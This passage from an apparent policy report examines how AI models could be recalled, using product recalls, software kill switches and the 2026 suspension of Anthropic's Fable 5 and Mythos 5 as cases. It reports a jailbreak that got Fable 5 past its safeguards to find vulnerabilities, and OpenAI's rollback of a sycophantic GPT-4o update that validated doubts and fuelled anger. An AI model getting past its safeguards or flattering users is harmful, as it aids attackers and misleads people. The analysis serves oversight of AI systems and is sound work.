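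American states have mainly used vehicle registration to remind owners of open recalls. Four states used NHTSA grants to notify owners of 9.5 million open recalls, and owners later got repairs for nearly 2 million of them, or about 21%. Some would have gone to a dealer without the notice. NHTSA warns that refusing to register cars with open recalls would most hurt poorer households, which tend to own older cars and may have no other transport.

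### Duties, penalties and loss of service

These cases involve three kinds of pressure that people often treat as one. A government can require the maker to reach a recall target, punish the user for keeping the product, or deny the user something required to use it, such as a registration.

The evidence is strongest for imposing a duty on the maker. Such a duty preceded high completion rates in Australia and New Zealand, including in places that weren't yet refusing registration. The duty has to cover results, because American carmakers already had to send letters, yet NHTSA reports that many still don't buy better contact data because of the cost. A binding target would give them a reason to pay for it.

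Differences between carmakers also suggest that their effort matters. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* shows that at the end of 2019, under the same American rules, one carmaker had completed over 90% of its Takata recalls while several were below 70%. But some carmakers had a harder job than others. *Application of behavioural insights to understand the Australian recall of Takata Airbags* (Biddle and Zhang, 2021) found that replacement varied with the value of the car and the owner's relative wealth.

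Moderate evidence supports denying registration as an addition to such a duty, but nobody has measured its effect alone. Penalties on users have the least evidence behind them. Britain can fine someone £2,500 for driving an unsafe vehicle, but there is no completion rate to show whether this gets more cars repaired.

A duty on makers and cloud companies would be the easiest recall measure to apply to AI. A regulator could set a single deadline for a developer to account for every copy it hosts or has licensed, and for each cloud company to account for the copies on its machines. The rules should require developers to count confirmed deletions separately from unanswered messages, because otherwise a developer could report 99.9% completion while some customers were still using the model. For business customers, the fleet example suggests finding the person in charge of each installation and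 helping them move to a replacement.

Loss of service would work against any copy that depends on an account, a licence renewal or regular updates. The developer might not need to know who had the copy, since a licensing server can block the renewal automatically. Stopping updates alone is weaker, because the existing version may run for years without them.

A regulator could directly notify or penalise only the model holders it can identify, which would include a company that signed a licence but not someone who downloaded the model anonymously.

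## Software and devices that makers changed or disabled remotely

A company that can reach its products over the internet can send a warning to every device, make the device less useful or stop it working. It doesn't need its customers' addresses to do this, and it may not need their cooperation. An AI developer could do much the same with a model built into a phone or car.

### The Samsung Galaxy Note 7

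Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 phone in August 2016, and some of the batteries soon caught fire. On 2 September Samsung (2016) stopped sales and offered American owners a replacement. Few owners exchanged their phones at first, because few replacements were in the shops. Usage data cited by 9to5Google showed that people used the phone almost as much after the announcement as before it. TechYes' *Samsung* reports that owners had exchanged 25% of the phones by 20 September. Replacements became widely available the next day, and on 22 September Samsung said about half had been exchanged. Samsung also began sending a safety notice to every recalled phone, so the warning could reach owners who had missed the news. By 27 September, according to Fortune (2016), returns had passed 60%.

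These exchanges improved safety much less than one would expect from the percentages. Once replacements were available, 90% of owners chose another Note 7, and some of the new phones caught fire too. Samsung abandoned the product on 11 October. CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016) raised the number of recalled American phones from 1 million to 1.9 million, which counted both phones when an owner had swapped one Note 7 for another. The next day, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Bans All Samsung Galaxy Note7 Phones from Airplanes* (2016) announced a ban on carrying the phone on any flight.

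Samsung then used software updates to restrict the remaining phones. In early November it announced an update that limited battery charging to 60% and showed a reminder whenever the owner charged the phone, restarted it or turned on the screen. In December it announced another that would block charging and cut the phone off from mobile networks. Samsung had already disabled phones in New Zealand, Australia and Canada, according to Android Authority's *US Note 7 return rate at 93%, as US carriers reveal plans*.

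The table shows the US return rate at each stage. The last two rates come from Samsung and from Kaye (2017), *Statement from Chairman Elliot F. Kaye*. The number left is the recalled total minus the number returned.

| Date | Latest step | Share returned | Phones left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2016 | Exchange offer, few replacements in shops | 25% of 1 million | 750,000 |
| 22 September | Replacements widely available | About 50% | 500,000 |
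| 27 September | Safety notice sent to phones | Over 60% | Under 400,000 |
| Early November | Second recall and flight ban | Nearly 85% of 1.9 million | 285,000 |
| 9 December | Charging capped at 60% | Over 93% | 133,000 |
| Early January 2017 | Charging blocked by most carriers | Over 96% | 76,000 |
| 24 January | Update sent by all four big carriers | 97% | 57,000 |

The updates can't explain most of the 97% return rate, because owners had returned nearly 85% of the phones before Samsung limited charging. The phone was expensive, owners could get a full refund or a new phone, and the fires were on the news for weeks, a combination few recalled products have.

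The effect of the updates is harder to measure. In the five weeks after the charging cap, owners returned about 53% of the phones that were still out. In the six and a half weeks after Samsung announced the complete block on charging, they returned about 57% of what remained. The harsher update didn't visibly speed up returns, but the remaining owners were probably the most reluctant, so it may have kept returns from slowing down. Returns also understate its effect, because a phone that can't charge is much less likely to catch fire even if its owner never returns it.

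The mobile carriers had to distribute the final update, and Verizon, the largest of them, at first refused. It argued that an owner with no other phone might be unable to call for help (Pressman, 2016, *Here's How Samsung Will Disable Unreturned Galaxy Note 7 Devices*). Within weeks it reversed its decision and scheduled the update for 5 January, nine days after T-Mobile's.

Some phones never took the update. In mid-January Verizon still had "thousands" of customers using a Note 7, according to *Thousands of Verizon Customers Won't Turn in Samsung Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (Pressman, 2017). The company decided to redirect all their outgoing calls, except emergency calls, to customer service, and warned that it might bill them for the phone. Verizon redirected the calls on its own network, so this didn't depend on the phone accepting an update. Exempting emergency calls also met the company's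 earlier objection about emergencies.

### Adobe Flash

Samsung decided to disable the Note 7 after selling it, whereas Adobe built an end date into recent versions of Flash Player, a free program that ran games, videos and forms on websites. Flash Player had a long history of security holes. Adobe gave more than three years' notice and agreed the timing with some of the main browser makers (Adobe, 2021). Support ended on 31 December 2020, and the player blocked Flash content from 12 January 2021. Frontend Focus' *South African government releases its own browser just to re-enable Flash support* calls this a "time-bomb mechanism". Because the player checked the date itself, the block also worked on offline computers.

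The block worked on ordinary users, most of whom had no reason to resist it. But some organisations still depended on Flash after three years of warnings. McLeod's *No Flash?* (2021) reported that South Africa's tax agency published its own web browser so that people could keep filing Flash tax forms. According to a news report that Willison (2021) quotes, railway staff in the Chinese city of Dalian lost access to their train diagrams and restored it at 4:30 the next morning with a pirated copy of Flash. Kaspersky's *A world without Adobe Flash* (2021) cautions that accounts differ on how serious the incident was.

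Users had easier ways round the block. Versions from before mid-2020 had no end date, so anyone who had kept one could still use it. Adobe also let company administrators list websites where Flash would still run, though it discouraged this. Release notes reproduced in MalwareTips' *The End of Adobe Flash Player (EoL)* (2020) show that Adobe stopped issuing new versions everywhere except mainland China. Nobody seems to have counted the working copies that remained.

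Flash games and animations survived much better than the player. Volunteers wrote Ruffle, an emulator that runs Flash files without Adobe software, and the Internet Archive began using it in November 2020 to offer old games and animations. AI model weights are more like the Flash files than the player. A maker can disable the app that runs a model, but anyone who has copied the weights from it may be able to run them in another program.

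### Updates that owners have to install themselves

Much of the software on company servers changes only when an administrator changes it. Researchers can measure how quickly that happens by scanning the whole internet for servers with a known fault. On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a fault in a widely used encryption library that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. A fix was available the same day. The security researcher Robert Graham made the first three counts in this table, and the last came from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices.

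| Time after disclosure | Vulnerable servers | Share of first count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | About 600,000 | 100% |
| 1 month | 318,239 | 53% |
| 2 months | 309,197 | 52% |
| 2 years 9 months | 199,594 | 33% |

If administrators had kept patching at the first month's pace, about 169,000 servers would have been vulnerable after two months, but patching almost stopped. The counts are approximate because some networks block scans and Shodan used a different method, but other researchers found the same pattern. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) estimated that 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable at the start. Two days later the figure was 11%, and almost two months later it was still 3%.

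Durumeric and colleagues also ran a randomised trial, which product recalls lack. About three weeks after disclosure, they emailed a randomly chosen group of operators of vulnerable servers, and emailed the rest later. Within eight days, 39.5% of the first group had patched, compared with 26.8% of the second. The email raised patching by almost half, but six in ten of the operators who were sent it had still not patched.

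Log4Shell, a fault in the Java component Log4j, came to light in December 2021. It was harder to fix because many organisations didn't know which of their programs contained Log4j. The security company Tenable found the fault on about 10% of the machines and other systems it checked that month, and on 2.5% by October 2022, but 72% of organisations still had at least one vulnerable system. The 72% figure matters more if an attacker needs only one way in. Tenable also found that 29% of the vulnerable systems had been fixed before and become vulnerable again, for instance because someone added new software that contained an old version of Log4j.

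The faulty versions of Log4j have also stayed available. Sonatype, which runs the main public store of Java components, counted about 300 million downloads of Log4j in 2025, 13% of them versions vulnerable to Log4Shell. Developers' automated tools presumably made many of these vulnerable downloads without anyone choosing the old version. A company that recalls an AI model could have the same problem if its customers' scripts reinstall the model from an internal store whenever they set up a new server.

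### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

Patching a server usually takes minutes or hours, but removing something that a service depends on takes far longer. One example is the American programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from telephone and internet networks. Officials regarded the two Chinese manufacturers as a security threat, and a law passed in 2020 promised to reimburse smaller carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment.

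In July 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved applications covering $4.98 billion in costs, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion. The FCC could therefore fund only about 39.5% of each carrier's costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). By January 2024 only five participants had finished, and almost 40% of the carriers couldn't afford to complete the work without more money, TechYes reports. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and most carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish.

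The money helped, but most carriers missed the deadline. By 15 June, almost four years after approval, carriers had certified completion for 53 of 126 applications, or 42%, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). In the latest round of progress reports, 35% of carriers had trouble getting replacement equipment and 15% were short of workers. Others were delayed by weather or were waiting for permits, some for federal land. The FCC extended the deadline for 26 companies in May and four more in June (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*), and had granted further extensions by late September.

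The 42% is a share of applications, so a carrier that has replaced 95% of its equipment still counts as unfinished. The share of equipment removed is probably higher. But some of the certificates were wrong. Texas 10, a small carrier, certified that it had disposed of everything, then admitted it could not confirm this and paid $10,000 (FCC, 2026). According to CommLawCenter, a law firm's blog, the company had removed some of the equipment and then lost it. A Utah provider paid $11,000 over a similar failure (Law360, *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*).

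The regulator knew who these carriers were, and they had applied to take part and eventually had their costs covered. Most still needed years, because they had to keep their customers connected while they replaced network equipment. A hospital that has built its records system around one AI model would have a smaller job, since it wouldn't have to replace equipment on towers, but it too would need a tested replacement before it could switch the old model off.

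### What remote disabling requires

A maker can disable a product remotely only if the product connects to something the maker controls and accepts the maker's instruction. Phones and cars normally check that an update carries a valid digital signature, a code that only someone with the maker's secret key could have produced. The owner must also have no easy way to return to an older version of the software. Many phones store a version number in protected hardware and refuse to start software older than that version.

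The shares of phones that meet each condition multiply, much as reach and compliance do. Suppose that 95% of phones connect within a month, 98% of those install the update, and 99% of those can't return to the earlier version. The maker has then disabled 92% of the phones (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99). An end date like the one in Flash removes the need for a connection, but only if the maker built it in before release, and an owner may be able to defeat it by setting the clock back.

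| Condition | Model in a phone | Model in a car | Model on a company's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Usually every day | Often, but some cars have no signal or a lapsed data plan | The customer decides, and some servers have none |
| Accepting the update | Usually automatic for the maker's own model; other apps may wait for the owner | The maker controls it, but the driver may have to agree | An administrator normally decides |
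| No return to an older copy | Hard for most owners, unless someone has copied the model file out | Hard for most owners | Easy from a backup, unless the maker has locked the file |

Models on phones are easiest to recall when they are part of the operating system. On many Android phones, Google's small Gemini Nano model runs through a system service that downloads and updates it, so Google could replace the model without touching the owner's other apps. Models inside independent apps are less secure. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun and colleagues (2021) examined 1,468 Android apps that contained machine-learning models. They found that 41% did nothing to protect the model file, and they could extract models from 66% of the apps that did. Those models were mostly small and specialised, and protection may have improved since. But an update that disables an app does not remove copies of the model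 file that people have already made.

Carmakers already recall AI features by sending new software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States and remotely added warnings and checks to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. A carmaker can update most of its cars this way without a dealer visit, so the low response to recalls among owners of old cars matters much less. But the fix still has to be adequate. In April 2024, after further crashes, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's remedy. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the change and could easily reverse it.

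A model running on a customer's own server is the hardest of these cases to disable remotely. If the developer has handed over an ordinary model file, the customer can disconnect the server, decline the update or restore a backup, and the developer can't prevent this remotely. The developer has more control if it supplies the weights in encrypted form, with software that unlocks them only while a licence is valid. Specialised hardware can also prevent the server's administrator from accessing the unlocked weights. The developer has to set this up before delivery, because it can't lock a file that the customer already holds in readable form.

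### The risks of an off-switch

Many security specialists would object that a remote off-switch is dangerous. Whoever steals the keys, or can put pressure on the company that holds them, can switch off every device at once. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in a signed update to network-management software from SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. Accidents can be as disruptive as attacks. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, grounding flights and delaying hospital appointments. Makers can also misuse their control. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindle readers because the seller lacked the rights to the book. Amazon refunded the customers and later apologised.

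Most of this risk exists already, because anyone who controls the updates for a phone can disable it, whether or not the maker has planned for a recall. A phone without updates would be unsafe for other reasons. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has faced this problem with home internet routers. In March 2026 it banned sales of new foreign-made models as a security risk, but the ones already in homes still needed security fixes. In May it extended the deadline for manufacturers to send those fixes from March 2027 to January 2029, according to Daily Security Review's *FCC Extends Foreign Router Update Window to 2029 Amid Volt Typhoon*. The FCC evidently judged that cutting off the manufacturers' access would be worse than leaving it open.

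Makers can also limit the damage from a mistaken or malicious order. They can require several people to approve it, send it to 1% of devices first, and disable only the AI feature so that the phone still makes calls and the car still drives. Verizon's exception for emergency calls is a good model. These measures don't fully protect against a government that orders the company to use the switch, so the law should limit such orders and allow appeals against them.

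This reply is convincing for phones and cars, but weaker for company servers. A bank or ministry that runs its own copy of a model often does so to avoid depending on an outside company, and a remote switch would add a new risk. An expiring licence is a reasonable compromise. If a licence lasts 90 days and the developer stops renewing it, every properly locked copy will stop within 90 days, and after 45 days on average if the renewal dates are evenly spread. The bank can load each new licence by hand, so the developer doesn't need access to its network. A shorter licence would make a recall faster, but would leave the bank less time to find a replacement if the developer went bankrupt or made a mistake.

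## Hosted AI models that were withdrawn from users

A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it by refusing requests, without waiting for anyone's phone or server to update. The best-documented case of a company doing this under government orders is from June 2026, when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after releasing them.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to find weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates both releases to 9 June.

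### From the order to the cut-off

The suspension began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon took this to government officials on Thursday evening. The government telephoned Anthropic at 1pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company, but Anthropic left them running.

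Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter from the Commerce Department ordering the company to end access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. American citizens could lawfully have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it ended access for everyone.

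The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute, and he published the script's log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). IsDown, a website that copies companies' status notices, preserved Anthropic's notice in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Amazon's in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

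| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00pm | Government asks Anthropic by telephone to remove both models within 90 minutes |
| 5:21pm | Written order reaches Anthropic |
| 8:50pm | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access |
| 9:01pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's app and coding tool |
| 9:26pm | Amazon's cloud service tells customers that it is revoking access |
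| 9:57pm | Willison's script gets its last answer |
| 9:59pm | The script's next call fails |

Willison therefore lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the written order, and about nine hours after the telephone call. Some accounts, including *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane, count the 90 minutes from the written order instead. That would put the deadline at 6:51pm, three hours before Willison lost access.

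Most of the delay probably had little to do with engineering. Three and a half hours passed between the letter and Anthropic's status notice, and in that time the company had to read the order, decide how to comply and prepare an announcement. The model kept answering Willison for 67 minutes after the notice, perhaps because Anthropic switched it off in stages. A company that had already made the decision and rehearsed the procedure could presumably withdraw a model much faster.

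Willison's script tested only his own access through the API, so customers in other regions or on other platforms may have lost the model earlier or later. But Axios also reported that access ended at about 10pm, so his experience was probably typical. By comparison, Samsung needed almost five months to get back 97% of its Galaxy Note 7 phones.

### Cloud platforms and lingering access

Anthropic also sold the models through other companies, so withdrawing them meant ending access there as well as on its own servers. Amazon told its cloud customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across all products of its Copilot coding assistant the same day. By early the next morning, requests were also failing at the web-hosting company Netlify, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Google and Microsoft offered the models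 too, and Anthropic's later promise to re-enable access on both platforms implies that they had cut it off, though the exact times are unknown.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig thought some routes to the models might stay open. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, it advised businesses to look for internal tools that called the models under another name, and for suppliers that might still pass requests to them. This advice was a precaution, and no published report seems to describe a cloud customer who kept using Fable 5 after that night. The small monitoring site behind AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* checked Anthropic's API and OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, every five minutes during the suspension and found the model offline.

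The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that Anthropic had given about 200 organisations an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and that some of them kept it after the order. Two American companies, Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, confirmed that they still had access. Anthropic told ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that the agency would no longer get the access it had been offered. The government's letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the order did not cover Mythos Preview. Such a gap could weaken a recall as much as a failure to carry it out, because an earlier version may have the same dangerous ability. An order needs to list the versions it covers as carefully as a car recall lists model years.

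American officials and company executives said the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. The article doesn't name the models, so the officials and executives may have meant Mythos Preview.

As a rough estimate, Anthropic and its partners removed close to 100% of public access to the two named models within five hours of the written order. Several conditions made this easier than a future recall might be. The weights stayed on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Anthropic objected publicly but complied, under threat of criminal penalties. Amazon, the cloud partner whose part in the shutdown is best documented, had originally raised the alarm. A cloud company that doubted the danger, or was based in a country that opposed the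 order, might have acted more slowly.

Anthropic withdrew access to Fable 5 without destroying the model. It developed and tested new safeguards for the model during the suspension, so some staff were presumably still running the model. Users kept whatever they had already obtained from it, including any working attack code.

### A model that few customers depended on

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but after three days few of them can have relied on it. GitHub was still rolling it out gradually, and only on some paid plans. Business customers couldn't use it there until an administrator switched it on.

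Anthropic's previous top model, Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout as a substitute, and the error message that ended Willison's test included an instruction to use it. Requests for Fable 5 weren't redirected automatically, so software that specified it by name stopped working until someone changed the name or the program itself switched to another model.

Moving every user to a replacement model can overload it. IsDown (2026) lists a fault with Opus 4.8 at 10:03pm, four minutes after Willison's script failed. Displaced Fable users may have caused it, but Opus 4.8 had several more faults over the next few days, so the timing could have been a coincidence. A company planning a recall would still be wise to reserve computing capacity for the replacement.

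Withdrawing Fable 5 hurt some users. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

### Whether the order was lawful

No American law lets the government recall a dangerous AI model as such, so the Commerce Department relied on export controls. These let it require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The department can impose the requirement immediately and privately by sending an "is informed" letter to notify one company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

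Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the licence requirement to foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology. The department didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

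The harder legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer the weights would probably qualify, but an ordinary user only sends prompts and gets answers, without seeing the weights or the code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

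The government has two possible replies. The first is that access might slowly transfer the technology, because foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers (distillation). The Harvard essay considers this weak because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from them. The second is that some answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, are themselves controlled technology. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this arguable, but it would justify blocking dangerous answers more readily than blocking every foreign user.

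Rozenshtein called the legal basis "plausible" before the letter became public, but the later Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models Looks Increasingly* quotes a former Commerce Department adviser, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who thought the letter so badly drafted that it might not cover chatbot or API access. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

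Four members of Congress, two from each party, also criticized the procedure, asking in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the department had skipped a consultation that the law requires before it controls an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no review by other departments and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, had sued on 23 June to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, probably before any court could decide whether access counts as an export.

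This legal basis covers only foreigners, which could limit future recalls. Everyone lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. If AI companies start checking nationality, as Greenberg Traurig advised business customers to consider, the same order would leave Americans with full access. That may suit a government worried about foreign spies, but it would do little about a model that was dangerous in anybody's hands.

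### Whether the danger justified it

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials believed that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more powerful Mythos 5. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the result an operable cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

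The public evidence mostly supports Anthropic on this point, though much of it comes through Anthropic. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 100 security researchers objected to the ban, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The government may have had other evidence. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a telephone call, but officials haven't published that evaluation.

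The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic had refused to act. Sacks said the government had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call. Security experts told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times carried, that a fix would take weeks. Both accounts could therefore be largely true if Anthropic was willing to repair the model but declined to withdraw it within 90 minutes.

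Suspending a model before the evidence is complete can be reasonable, because most customers lose little from a few days without a new product, whereas a successful attack on a power grid can't be undone. But that justifies only a short pause with a prompt review, and this suspension lasted 18 days. The government also weakened its case by acting so soon after release. Axios reports that Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times and that they hadn't objected. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved the model. Because the government was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, some observers suspected a political motive, which Sacks denied.

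Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. It objected that no model can resist every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases.

### Repair and return

The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that the permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod reports running it on Bedrock that day.

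Anthropic repaired Fable 5 before bringing it back. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and reports that this blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic applied the repair on its own side, so every returning user got it. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster reports of misuse.

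The lasting damage may be to customers' trust, especially abroad. Gizmodo reports that President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. A Congressional Research Service report, summarised by MeriTalk, found that the suspension had renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American AI. If those countries run models on their own machines, the next recall will reach fewer copies. A government that wants to remain able to recall hosted models therefore has a reason to do so sparingly and to explain each recall.

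### OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update

A company can also withdraw a faulty version of a model without being ordered to. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

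According to the account OpenAI published on 2 May, the company had concluded by Sunday 27 April that the updated model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced the problem but didn't remove it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

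The rollback took much longer than the Fable shutdown, even though OpenAI acted willingly and controlled the model. Replacing a model is more delicate than refusing requests for it, because the service has to keep working for everyone during the change. The quick change to the instructions was a useful stopgap that a company could combine with a full recall.

OpenAI also needed about two days to recognise the fault. Automated tests and trials with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A fault that appears only in ordinary use may take longer to notice than to remove.

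Few people objected to losing a version that was only days old, but people protested when OpenAI later retired GPT-4o altogether. The previous version was also familiar and safe enough to restore. A rollback won't help if the previous version has the same dangerous ability.

### National blocks of ChatGPT and DeepSeek

When Anthropic and OpenAI withdrew hosted models, they cut off users everywhere. A national regulator usually has power only within its borders, and people can often get around its restrictions.

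Italy's data-protection authority made the first well-known attempt at the end of March 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and age checks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half over the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Searches for tools that disguise a user's location rose, as did use of the anonymous network Tor. The recovery suggests that many programmers had either regained access or found a substitute within days.

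In January 2025 the same authority turned to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot had just become one of the world's most downloaded apps. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and wasn't subject to European law. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, and the authority ordered a block on 30 January. DeepSeek agreed with South Korea's privacy regulator to suspend new downloads there from 15 February, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The regulator could only advise users not to enter personal information. Downloads resumed in late April.

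| Block | What stopped | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | OpenAI's service for visitors from Italy | Connections routed through other countries |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | New downloads from the main app stores | Installed apps and, at least at first, the website |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | New downloads from app stores | Installed apps and the website |

In the European Union's terms, removing an app from a store is a withdrawal rather than a recall. Apple and Google can stop new downloads within hours, which helps when an app is still spreading, but people who already have the app can keep using it. DeepSeek's existing users had arrived in a rush during the weeks before regulators acted. OpenAI's block in Italy cut off existing users too, because the company refused their connections. Without the company's help, a regulator has to ask internet providers to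 block the website, and people can get around that with the same tools Italians used in 2023.

Neither regulator could have removed DeepSeek's R1 model by closing the company's app and website, because DeepSeek had already published the model's weights and other companies were running copies on their own servers. Microsoft began offering a copy to its cloud customers on 29 January, the day before Italy ordered its block.

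## Attachment and dependence as reasons to resist withdrawal

Some people will resist losing an AI model even if they accept that it has faults. They may be fond of it or have built their work around it. A kind letter explaining the withdrawal might help someone who is fond of a chatbot, but it won't help a hospital whose records system needs the model to run.

### Why owners ask more than the market price

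People often ask more to give something up than they would have paid to get it, which economists call the *endowment effect*. In an experiment published in 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler divided 77 students at random into three groups. They gave each student in the first group a coffee mug and asked for a selling price. They asked students in the second group how much they would pay for a mug. Students in the third group chose between receiving a mug and receiving various amounts of cash.

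The median seller wanted $7.12 for a mug, the median buyer offered $2.87, and the median student in the third group valued one at $3.12. Students in that group faced the same choice as the sellers, since both would leave with either a mug or money. The sellers' extra $4 therefore seems to come from already having the mug.

The effect isn't universal. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap disappeared for mugs when participants could practise the pricing method and answer anonymously. But if the effect applies to guns, it would help explain why a fair market price doesn't satisfy every owner. New Zealand paid prices based on the market, which wouldn't have satisfied an owner who wanted NZ$2,000 for a NZ$1,000 rifle.

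New Zealand's police expected some owners to feel this way. According to the Office of the Auditor-General, they planned their publicity around 20 "personas", or profiles of likely participants. The "sentimentalist" had several guns of great financial or sentimental value and might be reluctant to part with them. The "reactive confirmer" would do the minimum the law required, without being deliberately difficult. The police adapted their messages to some extent for each profile. Permits to keep a banned gun also covered heirlooms and mementos.

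It is unclear whether this planning persuaded any owners who were sentimental about their guns. Interviewers spoke to 438 people at 19 collection events, and 93% were positive about the experience. The survey covered only people who took part, and owners who stayed at home might have answered very differently. The police had no formal way of tracking opinion among gun owners in general.

### How OpenAI removed, restored and retired GPT-4o

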